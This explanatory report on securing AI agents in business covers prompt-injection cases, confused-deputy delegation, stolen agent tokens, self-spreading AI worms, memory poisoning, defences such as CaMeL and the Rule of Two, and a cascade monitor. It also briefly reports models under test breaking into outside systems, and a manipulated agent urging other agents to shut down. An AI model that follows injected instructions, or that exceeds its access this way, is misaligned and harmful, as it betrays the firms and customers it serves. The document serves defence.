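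Microsoft counted only attempts, so it is unclear how many assistants changed their recommendations. The company added protections to Copilot, whose users can also inspect and delete what it has stored. The same weakness could cost more in a purchasing agent. If the mug firm's agent saved a note that one supplier was the most reliable, it might keep paying that supplier's higher prices, and each purchase would look like an ordinary business decision.

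### The confused deputy

Reid and colleagues use the term *confused deputy* for an agent that has permission to do something and does it at the request of an agent that doesn't. The term dates from 1988, when the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, which was allowed to write to a folder that also held its owner's billing records. A user who had no access to those records gave the name of the records file as the place to store some output. The compiler overwrote the records because it had checked its own permission to write there but not the user's.

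Attackers can exploit agents that pass work to each other. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni described a case in ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use for help-desk requests and internal records. By default, ServiceNow's agents could find each other and pass on tasks. Hostile text in a record could cause an agent with a harmless job to give a more powerful agent the task of changing or copying data. The agents used the permissions of the employee who had started the original task, not those of the person who had written the text.

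AppOmni demonstrated this but reported no attacks on real customers. ServiceNow replied that its agents were working as intended and clarified its documentation, leaving customers to change the settings themselves. Agents are much less useful if they can't get help from each other, but a customer who accepts the default may not realise that the least protected agent can reach whatever the most powerful one can.

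Reid and colleagues also note that organisations sometimes can't tell who an agent was acting for, for example because several people share its account. This makes a confused deputy hard to investigate, because the log records an authorised agent carrying out an authorised action but not who wanted it done.

### Stolen tokens and compromised tools

An attacker can also steal the credentials that an agent's tools use, without manipulating the model. In August 2025 attackers stole credentials from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, which talks to visitors on companies' websites. Drift held tokens that let it read and update its customers' sales records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. The attackers used these tokens to copy data from Salesforce for about ten days. Google, which investigated the theft, estimated that it could have affected more than 700 organisations.

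Salesloft said the intruders had access to its account on GitHub, a site where companies store code, from March to June, months before the thefts began. They later searched the copied records for more passwords and keys. The internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, though it had seen no misuse. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every Drift token on 20 August.

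The attackers did not need to deceive the chat agent, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped them. The tokens mattered because one supplier held access to hundreds of companies' records, so a breach of that supplier alone could expose them all.

Tools made for agents can also become malicious through an update. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that an add-on for sending email, which had worked properly for fifteen versions, had begun to send its developer a copy of every message. The add-on disappeared from the public registry after the discovery, but anyone who had installed it still had to remove it and replace any passwords sent by email.

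### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed limited access.

凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) summarises the fuller account, a draft report by Cathedral that the *Washington Post* reviewed. The agents used flaws in business software that Anthropic and other companies buy from outside suppliers. They reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and staff messages about advanced models. Anthropic says they also reached some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, code or model weights. It adds that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own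 software. If so, the 12 hours cover only the successful part of the attempt.

Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It switched off the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix, and it has found no sign that anyone else exploited the flaws.

The two companies mostly agree about which systems the agents reached, but not about how much that matters. Cathedral describes the result as a wake-up call, because weak points in ordinary office software were enough to endanger one of the most advanced AI companies. Anthropic says this exaggerates the implications for national security. It also accuses Cathedral of not disclosing everything it did and of breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

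Both have an interest in their version, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic needs its customers' confidence. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the *Post*'s invitation. He thought the researchers had found the kind of serious problems that many companies have, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. The accusation of incomplete disclosure is harder for outsiders to settle but, if correct, means that Cathedral's report leaves out part of its own test.

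### Which flaws attackers have used

Researchers have demonstrated many flaws that no criminal is known to have used. A real attack shows that a flaw can be exploited, as a demonstration does, but also that someone thought it worth exploiting.

| Case | Way in | Who used it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Prompt injection | Researchers | None |
| Cline | Prompt injection, then a stolen credential | Unknown attacker | Unwanted software, about 4,000 downloads |
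| *Agents of Chaos* | False identity | Researchers | A test agent's files |
| AI summary buttons | Planted memories | 31 companies | Not measured |
| ServiceNow | Confused deputy | Researchers | None |
| Salesloft Drift | Stolen tokens | Criminals | Sales records, possibly from over 700 organisations |
| Email add-on | Hostile tool | Its developer | Copied emails, number unknown |
| Anthropic | Flaws in suppliers' software | Security startup | Limited exposure of business data |

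The largest known theft in this group came from stolen credentials, and the Cline attacker also needed a stolen credential. A stolen token works reliably until someone revokes it, whereas a hostile prompt may fail or stop working after a model update. Public reports probably also undercount prompt injection. Salesforce's logs could show a token being used from an unfamiliar location, but an agent that follows a hostile instruction acts from its usual location with its usual credentials, so its owner may mistake the result for an ordinary error.

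### Attacks that pass from agent to agent

A false claim can spread through a group of agents by accident, but an attacker can also design one to spread. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built one for AI assistants in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024). Their test assistants drafted email replies using stored messages. A hostile message entered one assistant's store, and the assistant later copied the message's instructions into a reply, which carried them to the next assistant. The instructions could also make an assistant reveal personal data or send unwanted advertising.

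In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari studied agents with different jobs. One agent might read outside documents, another hold the customer list, and a third send email. None could leak the list alone, but an attacker could get it out with a hostile instruction that passed from one agent to the next and used each one's access. Dividing access among agents doesn't prevent this attack if they accept instructions from each other.

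Both studies used test systems and models that are now old, so their success rates don't apply to the agents of late 2026. But the basic mechanism requires only an agent that reads untrusted text and writes text for others, as most agents that handle email do.

Whether such a worm dies out depends on how many other agents each compromised agent compromises. Suppose an agent emails 20 contacts before someone stops it, one contact in ten uses an agent to read email, and the instruction works on 30% of those agents. Each compromised agent then compromises 0.6 others on average (20 × 0.1 × 0.3), and the outbreak fades. If half the contacts use such agents, the average rises to 3 and the outbreak grows, even though the agents are no easier to fool. The small number of agents in use may therefore have been part of the protection so far.

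*Agents of Chaos* tested agents in conditions closer to ordinary use, though also in a laboratory. A researcher persuaded someone else's agent to keep a link to a set of rules in its memory, then changed the rules. The agent tried to get other agents to shut down, and it shared the link with another agent without being asked. It passed the link on because sharing useful documents was part of normal cooperation, although nobody had designed the text to copy itself.

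Some real attacks partly fit this pattern. In February 2026 the security company Socket reported a worm in packages of code that programmers download. It spread through stolen developer credentials, as earlier worms had, but it also planted a hostile tool in the settings of coding agents to collect more secrets. An ordinary program, rather than the agents, did the copying. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a prompt that spread by itself from one company's agents to another's.

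### How attackers changed in 2026

Attackers have also begun to use agents. In late November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with software that security testers had developed to probe their clients' systems. The best known of these programs is Artex.

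The NCSC found no new weaknesses and no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The agents work faster, search more thoroughly, adjust immediately after a failure and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now, though later versions may be quieter. Otto (2026) reports in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reached a similar view in December. Tactics and targets were the same as before, but attackers could reach more organisations and try more routes into each.

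Otto also describes attacks that Italy's cybersecurity agency observed, in which the attackers organised their agents much like a business. One agent handed out tasks and reviewed the results, and five others did the work, from gathering information to keeping access once inside. The agents compromised large numbers of systems within hours without human help. Unlike a business, an attacker loses little when the coordinating agent makes a mistake, and can start again.

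The software also lets less skilled people carry out serious attacks. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted, including one in which Chinese undergraduates built tools for exploiting software flaws. Skill still matters somewhat, though. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors to help them run the free software. Gray expects a larger change if criminals start to sell it as a hosted service.

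Japan has the most detailed figures. Companies there must report leaks of personal data within days of discovering them. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com Staff, 2026) gives fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in October. The total since April was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous financial year.

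These figures are weaker evidence of AI's role in breaches than of the breaches themselves. Nippon.com reports that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but it doesn't give a share. One attack on a cloud provider can lead to reports from many of its customers, so the number of separate attacks may have grown less than the number of reports. On the other hand, Xinhua notes that the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms. The often-quoted total of 260 million people, about twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once.

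On 5 December the FBI warned that such attacks had been hitting government and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) includes two warnings that apply directly to agent-run businesses ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Attackers are taking over accounts and tokens that belong to software instead of people, because activity from them blends in with normal operations. Attackers can also hide prompts in emails, invoices and customer tickets to trick a company's AI tools into unauthorised actions. The FBI describes hidden prompts as something attackers can do and gives no count of cases.

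Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, writes that officials blamed technical problems rather than attacks for most of a series of American outages that autumn. The FBI named no culprits and announced no arrests.

Some break-ins had no human attacker. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had entered outside organisations' systems, and two of the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models had entered said they hadn't noticed (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*).

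### Do agents make firms less secure?

The usual reply is that defenders can also use agents to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. There is good evidence for part of this. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that AI lets people find and fix vulnerabilities "faster than ever". Large technology companies were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had repaired more than a thousand in a month.

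A patch protects a firm only after the firm installs it. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, has warned of a "patch wave", a rush of updates that organisations will have to apply quickly, according to The Record. Attackers can also learn from each published patch where the old flaw was, so a firm that takes a month to update may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw. A small firm that rents nearly all its software, like the mug firm, benefits more from patches because its suppliers install most of them.

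Defenders also hope to use agents to fight off attacks as they happen. Futurescot describes an NCSC plan in which some agents search a system for weaknesses while others detect and contain intrusions. But Martin writes that the NCSC's David Chismon thinks such defences are not yet mature enough to rely on, and expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* gives the same forecast. An agent that can isolate machines and cancel credentials needs wide access, which makes it a valuable target.

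The argument often confuses the threat from attackers' agents with the additional risks a firm takes on by running its own. Attackers' agents threaten every firm, including one that uses no AI, and faster repairs help counter that threat. Faster repairs help less with the risks of running agents, because no update can make a model separate instructions from data perfectly. They also help less when the systems involved work as designed, as Drift's tokens did and as ServiceNow's agents did, according to the company.

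Doing without agents therefore doesn't protect a firm from the autumn's attacks, but adding them probably makes it easier to attack unless it also limits what they can read and do. It is unknown how much easier, because nobody has published breach rates for similar firms with and without agents, and early adopters may differ from other firms in how well they handle security.

The NCSC's most useful finding is that good existing practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen. That includes break-ins by attackers' agents, which mostly use old weaknesses such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs. These agents can now find in minutes a key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The finding is less reassuring about attacks on a firm's own agents, where good practice is newer and less tested.

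It is still a sensible place to start, because an agent-run business tends to accumulate credentials. Each of the mug firm's four agents may need separate credentials for email, payments, suppliers and couriers, and trying out a new tool adds more. When a firm replaces an agent, the old tokens may keep working until someone looks for them, which may be easier to forget than collecting a departing clerk's office keys.

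## Limiting what each agent can do

An attacker who steals an agent's key, or an agent that misreads an instruction, can do only as much harm as the agent's access allows. The principle of least privilege is to give an agent only the access its current task needs. This is harder with agents than with ordinary software. A payroll program needs the same access every month, whereas an agent may need the stock record for one task and the company card for the next.

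### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

Least privilege can't work if agents share an account. If the mug firm's sales and purchasing agents both log in as "office", that account needs the permissions of both, and the logs don't show which of them acted. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running agent a persistent ID, detailed enough to tell identical copies apart, and naming a person responsible for it. They also advise against letting an agent borrow an employee's login, which usually allows far more than any single task requires.

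OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes a way to limit an agent's access to what its task requires. When someone gives an agent a task, the system creates a token that records who asked, which agent is running and what the task permits. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for a particular service and action. A separate credential manager keeps the long-lived passwords outside the model's context window, so a hostile message can't get the model to repeat them.

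Giving tokens a short lifetime helps mainly against theft. The attackers who stole Drift's tokens used them for about ten days, and tokens that expired after 15 minutes would have forced them to keep stealing new ones. A short lifetime does little about an agent's own mistakes. The PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds, so the damage depended on how much the token allowed the agent to do.

An agent's access can also grow without anyone deciding to expand it. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector change data, and advises firms to block the new function until someone has reviewed it.

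### Authority that shrinks at each handoff

Suppose the mug firm's orchestrator may spend $500 a day and needs 15 blank mugs. It gives the purchasing agent permission to spend up to $60 with one supplier that afternoon. If the purchasing agent starts a helper to fill in the order form, the helper's limit is $60 or less. Reid and colleagues call this *delegation scope attenuation*. It remedies the confused deputy problem because an agent handling a request uses only the permissions that came with the request, even if it could otherwise do more.

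Limiting the size of each grant does not limit total spending. If the orchestrator hands out ten grants of $60, its agents can spend $600 without any of them breaking a rule. The simulated firms that overpaid customers in Ma and colleagues' tests had much the same problem. The business needs to keep a running total, ideally in the account the money comes from.

Permissions can also go out of date while an agent is working, as the spending limit did in the hardware purchase. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking permissions again before every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. OpenAI says the check should be as close as possible to whatever it protects, so that the payment service itself enforces a payment limit. Neither Knight Capital's $2 million limit nor the code freeze at Replit was connected to the software that did the damage.

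Such a check is ordinary code, so it is fast, and persuasive wording in an email cannot change its result. But it only establishes whether the agent is permitted to do something, so it can allow actions that nobody wanted. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it to keep processing invoices. The supplier is on the approved list and the price is within the limit, but the agent has committed the company to a contract, which was not part of its job. OpenAI's solution is to require separate approval for any new commitment, whatever its price.

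### A refund agent with a spending limit

Suppose the mug firm adds an agent that handles complaints and may refund up to $50 at a time without approval. The payment processor enforces the limit, so the agent can't exceed it, no matter what it reads or writes.

| What goes wrong | Does the $50 limit stop it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters $4,000 instead of $40 | Yes | |
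| Hidden text in an email asks for a $900 refund | Yes | |
| A customer gets $40 back six times for one $40 order | No | A cap at the price of the order |
| An impostor asks for the money on a different card | No | Refunds only to the card that paid |
| Fifty strangers each report a broken $12 mug that arrived intact | No | A daily total, or a photo of the damage |
| The sales agent has already given store credit for the same complaint | No | One record of all compensation |
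| The agent mentions another customer's address in its reply | No | Access only to the order in question |
| The firm owes a customer $80 | It blocks a correct refund | A person who can approve it |

The limit on each refund is weak without a limit on the total. An agent that issues ten refunds of $50 a minute can pay out $30,000 in an hour. With a daily cap of $300, the firm loses at most $300 a day until somebody notices. The cap creates a smaller problem, because fraudsters who use up the $300 early in the day also stop honest customers from getting refunds that day.

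A spending limit keeps each loss small, but the number of losses still depends on the agent's judgement. An agent could stay within the limit and grant an undeserved $12 refund, for example. Most of the lenient deals that Project Vend's manager agent approved would probably have fallen under any limit loose enough to be useful.

### How CaMeL keeps text from steering actions

The refund limit reduces the damage after a hostile email has influenced the agent. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, is meant to prevent the email from determining the agent's actions. It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to split an agent into two models, one that makes decisions and one that reads untrusted material. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how CaMeL works.

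Suppose the mug firm's owner writes, "Find the latest invoice from our mug supplier and pay it."

1. The *planner* sees this request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the inbox. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the supplier's latest email, extract the amount and the account number, make the payment.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The results stay in the program's variables, where the planner can't see them.
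3. A second model, the *quarantined* model, reads the email. It has no tools. It can return only the values the program asked for, here an amount and an account number.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The labels follow the value into anything that the program calculates from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the firm's policies to the labels. One policy might allow payments only to account numbers from the firm's own supplier list.

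If the email contains an instruction to forward the customer list, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards anything. The attacker can still write a false account number into the invoice, and the quarantined model may well return it. The labels help here by marking such data as untrusted. In a similar example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a program takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address stays marked as untrusted as it moves through the program, so a policy can block its use.

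Untrusted text can still have some influence. If the owner's request leads the planner to write "cancel the order if the supplier reports a delay", an attacker can trigger the cancellation with an email reporting a delay. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering*. They also acknowledge that the interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even when untrusted text determined which value the program chose.

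CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents send each other messages. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an orchestrator, a database agent and a messaging agent, all running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. They asked the orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of a firm's job applicants. The database contained a malicious instruction to send the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator correctly treated this instruction as data. The orchestrator then pasted the summary, including the malicious instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole text as a request from its user, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

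Even in a structured handoff, a field can carry a hostile sentence into the next agent's prompt. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by splitting each handoff into two compartments, one for the instruction and one for anything that came out of a tool. The receiving planner can't read the tool output, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains or depends on it.

### Placeholders and the Rule of Two

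Replacing real values with placeholders is simpler than CaMeL and protects less. It keeps an agent from leaking a customer's address, but a hostile email could still cause the agent to refund the wrong order.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) combines placeholders with a fixed plan. Before reading any outside material, the model lists every action that will change something, leaving placeholders for details it doesn't yet know. Software later fills these in with values the agent has found. The software carries out an action only if the recipient, the amount and the object all appear in the user's own request. It would carry out "Refund $40 on order 118", but would ask the user about "Refund whoever complained this morning", because the customer's name appears only in an email that anybody could have written.

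Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits agents without needing a special interpreter. Under the rule, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things within one session: process untrustworthy input, reach sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate with the outside. If a job needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

The mug firm's sales agent has all three properties. It could keep reading strangers' emails and customer records if a person approved every quote before it went out. It could reply by itself if it saw only the public price list. Or it could keep its full access and answer only known customers, but the firm would then turn away new ones, such as the stranger who wants 40 mugs. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could research on the internet first,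 then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

CaMeL tries to let an agent keep all three properties by controlling how they connect, while the Rule of Two removes one of them. Removing a property is easier to understand and check, but it is also easy to undo by accident. If one agent reads strangers' emails and passes its notes to another that can see records and make payments, the second agent is also reading untrusted text and so has all three properties.

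Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it does not cover agents' own mistakes or excessive access. PocketOS's agent could have satisfied the rule, since no hostile text was involved. Meta also says that users may approve a warning without reading it. Meta published no measurements of how many attacks the rule prevents.

### Measured protection and lost usefulness

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a simulated environment with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, team chat and travel. It also includes 35 hostile goals, hidden as instructions in the material the agent reads. Pairing tasks with goals gives 949 attacked runs. In November 2026 Xu and colleagues reported results for 15 models with public weights, 13 of them small enough to run on modest hardware.

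| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.9% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 3.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 1.5% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 0.1% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the agent's own model writes the rules that software then enforces: a list of permissions, a map of tool calls, or a planned sequence with a checklist. If the model writes a bad rule, the software enforces it and the attack gets through. A mistake in a CaMeL program more often stops the program from running, which happened in 68% of runs with one small model. CapLite derives its rules from the tools' descriptions and the user's request, so a weak model can make the task fail but can't loosen the rules.

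Xu and colleagues designed CapLite and also adapted its rivals to small models, which most of the rivals weren't designed for, so the comparison probably favours CapLite. The zero is credible because it follows from the design, but it covers only actions. CapLite doesn't restrict what the agent writes in a message to the right person. It also doesn't defend against an attacker who only wants a particular sentence in the agent's answer, which for a business might recommend a bad supplier. The attack figures leave out the one hostile goal of this kind.

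In October 2026 Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five commercial models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by less than one further point for those two. Most failures occurred because agents committed to a plan too early. An agent without CaMeL can look at a result and decide that it needs another step, whereas a CaMeL agent can take only the steps its planner foresaw. Some planners also failed to foresee that a helper might return data for the wrong dates, so the program went on to use that data.

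The same study measured attacks on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving each agent CaMeL reduced both rates to 0.5% or less, and multi-CaMeL reduced them to zero. But even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, and attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in 1.5% of runs. These results suggest that a firm using one of the strongest models would complete noticeably fewer tasks in order to prevent attacks that rarely succeed.

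That conclusion depends on the attacks used, which were fixed in advance. The tests also ran without data-flow policies, so they measured only CaMeL's protection of the plan. CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens as an undefended agent in Xu and colleagues' tests, and *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences that rely on prompts or filters.

### Filters and models trained to resist

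Filters look for hostile instructions before the agent reads them, and AI companies train models to ignore such instructions. Both leave the agent free to change its plan, so they barely reduce its usefulness. Training has produced large gains. For Claude Opus 5, a model from mid-2026, The Decoder reports no successful attack in 129 scenarios with a browser agent, though that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8.

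OpenAI's August 2026 results are similar. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an automated attacker that addressed GPT-5.6 Sol directly succeeded in about 0.05% of attempts. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages or files worked in 3.77% of attempts. These rates come from OpenAI's tests and don't measure the chance of a breach at a real firm.

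The environment an agent works in can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempted attacks in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success would have been almost certain long before the 200th, so some test situations were probably much harder to attack than others.

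Attackers who study a defence and adjust their messages succeed much more often than fixed tests suggest. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two earlier studies in which adaptive attackers beat nearly all the published defences they faced. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The highest success rate, averaged across the defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Filters and trained models that did well on the fixed tests let through up to half of the adaptive attacks.

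*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could be made to reveal secrets from their instructions, using an attacker that learned over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Checking the model's output with ordinary code prevented leaks throughout. Such a check is easy for secrets because software can search for a known secret, but it can't identify an undeserved refund from the wording alone.

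OpenAI, which sells the models, advises firms not to rely solely on instructions or a reviewing model to prevent an action that must never happen automatically. A model that resists attacks is still worth using, because it reduces how often the other limits are needed and completes almost as many tasks as a less resistant one.

### An agent that can't do harm may not do the job

Some of the safest results in Xu and colleagues' tests came from agents that did too little to be useful, which also made them hard to misuse. DRIFT let no attack through on four of the models, but those models completed fewer than 10% of their tasks under its protection. Progent's rules were both too strict and too loose. They blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes that agents tried to make under attack, but still let hundreds of attacks through.

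How much to restrict an agent depends on how much an attack could cost. Suppose CaMeL prevents a strong model from finishing 14 of every 100 tasks, roughly the drop on AssetOpsBench, and a person does those tasks instead at $5 each. This adds an average of 70 cents per task the agent receives. If one email in 1,000 is hostile and 2% of the hostile ones succeed, one task in 50,000 leads to a loss. CaMeL then saves money only if the average loss is more than $35,000.

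The refund agent with its $300 daily cap can't lose that much before somebody looks, so the cap is the better choice. That conclusion doesn't carry over to an agent that could send out the whole customer database. The calculation also assumes that somebody notices the 14 unfinished tasks and that attackers don't react. If an email works once, attackers will soon send it again, and the rate of one in 1,000 would then be far too low.

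A firm can also restrict some of an agent's actions more than others. OpenAI suggests identifying the most serious action an agent can complete before another independent decision, and requiring approval at that point. The mug firm's sales agent might answer questions about delivery freely but need a person's consent to change where a parcel goes. Approving the outgoing message comes too late to prevent some harms, because an agent that has read a confidential record may already have disclosed it by another route.

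### When a fixed workflow is enough

CaMeL's planner writes a new program for every request. If the requests are nearly all alike, a person can write the program once and test it. Reid and colleagues advise firms to consider such a fixed workflow before using an agent.

For the mug firm's refunds, a model could read each complaint and choose one of four labels: damaged, late, wrong item or other. Ordinary software would then look up the order, confirm that the firm had delivered it in the past 30 days and had not already refunded it, and return the price to the card used to pay. Complaints labelled "other" would go to a person instead. A hostile email could at most make the model choose the wrong label. Dishonest customers could still claim that an intact mug had arrived broken, as they can with an agent or a human clerk.

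The workflow can't handle cases its designer didn't expect. If a third of complaints end up as "other", the firm has automated less than it hoped, and it will be tempted to add labels until nobody understands the rules. An agent is likely to be better at finding out why a parcel has been in a depot for nine days, because that takes several steps that depend on each other. A workflow also can't look for another way round an obstacle, which is a drawback when a supplier's website is down but would have prevented the loss of PocketOS's database.

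### What OWASP, AIUC-1 and NIST ask for

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common website flaws, publishes a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. It describes risks such as hijacked goals, misused tools, abuse of identity and privileges, poisoned memory and cascading failures, and suggests ways to reduce them, though OWASP cannot make anyone follow its advice.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, and its requirements apply only to companies that seek certification. Reid and colleagues note that it requires execution logging, which means recording what each agent did and passed on. Logging helps a company find out which agent sent a payment, but it doesn't stop the payment.

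NIST, the American government's standards institute, has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its AI centre has summarised public comments on agent security, though the summary imposes no duties. NIST's older guidance on *zero trust* is more concrete. In it, NIST advises organisations to decide on access each time and not to trust a request merely because it comes from inside their own network. This is close to the fresh check that Reid and colleagues recommend for agents. Private firms can generally choose whether to follow the guidance. OpenAI points out that a separate draft on how agents should prove their identity is one group's work in progress and not yet an internet standard.

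A contract can make any of these binding, for instance if a large customer or an insurer insists on it. It is unknown whether compliance reduces incidents, because there are no incident rates to compare between firms that comply and similar firms that don't. Even with those rates, the comparison would be difficult, because firms that volunteer for an audit were probably more careful to begin with.

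## Detecting failures, stopping agents and restoring the business

Limits on access keep some failures small, but a firm still has to notice a failure, stop it and repair the damage. Suppose the mug firm's supplier starts selling blank mugs in boxes of 12 instead of singly. At 9:00 on Monday the orchestrator asks for 15 mugs, the purchasing agent enters 15 on the order, and the supplier charges $450 for 15 boxes, or 180 mugs. The firm's only spending limit is $500 a day, so the payment goes through. At 9:20 the sales agent, which has instructions to clear surplus stock, finds 180 mugs in the stock record and starts emailing a half-price offer to 300 past customers.

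### Noticing that something is wrong

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) warns that when an agent fails silently, with no error message, the wrong result may only appear much later.

The simplest way to detect such a failure is to check what each agent passes to the next. Reid and colleagues suggest doing this with either fixed rules, such as an allowed range, or a second model that flags implausible content. A rule that holds any order for blank mugs above $100 would have caught Monday's mistake before the firm paid. But a rule covers only problems that somebody foresaw. A second model might flag 180 mugs as a strange order for such a small firm, though it may miss the same problems as the first model.

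Some failures show up only in the pattern of activity across several agents. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, May 2026) describes a monitor that watches four channels at once: messages, shared memory, tool results and the agents' execution behaviour. After each turn, it estimates how strongly every agent influences every other. One agent counts as influencing another if its activity helps predict what the other does next better than the other's history alone.

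These estimates form a table, and the monitor tracks its two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two dominant patterns of influence. A warning begins when λ₁ and the sum λ₁ + λ₂ both rise while the gap, 1 − λ₂/λ₁, shrinks. A shrinking gap suggests that separate patterns of influence are becoming linked, so that an error can keep circulating, whereas rising influence alone could just mean that the agents are busy. The monitor confirms a cascade at once if a strong enough path connects the agents and either the change is abrupt or influence has spread over several channels. Otherwise it waits about 1/gap turns (four turns for a gap of 0.25) to see whether the warning persists.

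Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on 727 scenarios in each of four agent frameworks. With its alarm set to go off on 5% of harmless runs, it caught 79% of cascades overall, and 74% within five turns. On the AutoGen framework, it caught 87%, compared with 65% for the best other live detector and 71% for a language model that read the whole record afterwards. When the researchers gave CASPIAN only the agents' messages, it caught 61% overall, so a firm that logs only those messages would lose much of the benefit.

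The scenarios came from collections of attacks, so it is unclear how well CASPIAN would detect an honest mistake about box sizes. More than three quarters of the scenarios contained an attack, a far higher share than a business would normally see. If a firm ran 1,000 jobs a day and one contained a real cascade, the monitor would raise about 50 false alarms at the published rates and would probably catch the real one, so about one alarm in 64 would be genuine. Such alarms can reasonably trigger a short delay or a second check, but a firm that shut everything down each time would be closed most of the day.

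### Stopping the agents

An electrical circuit breaker cuts the current when it gets too high. The software version, which the programmer Michael Nygard popularised in *Release It!* (2007), sits between two programs and normally lets requests through. After a set number of failures, it opens and blocks all requests. Later it lets one test request through and closes again if that request succeeds.

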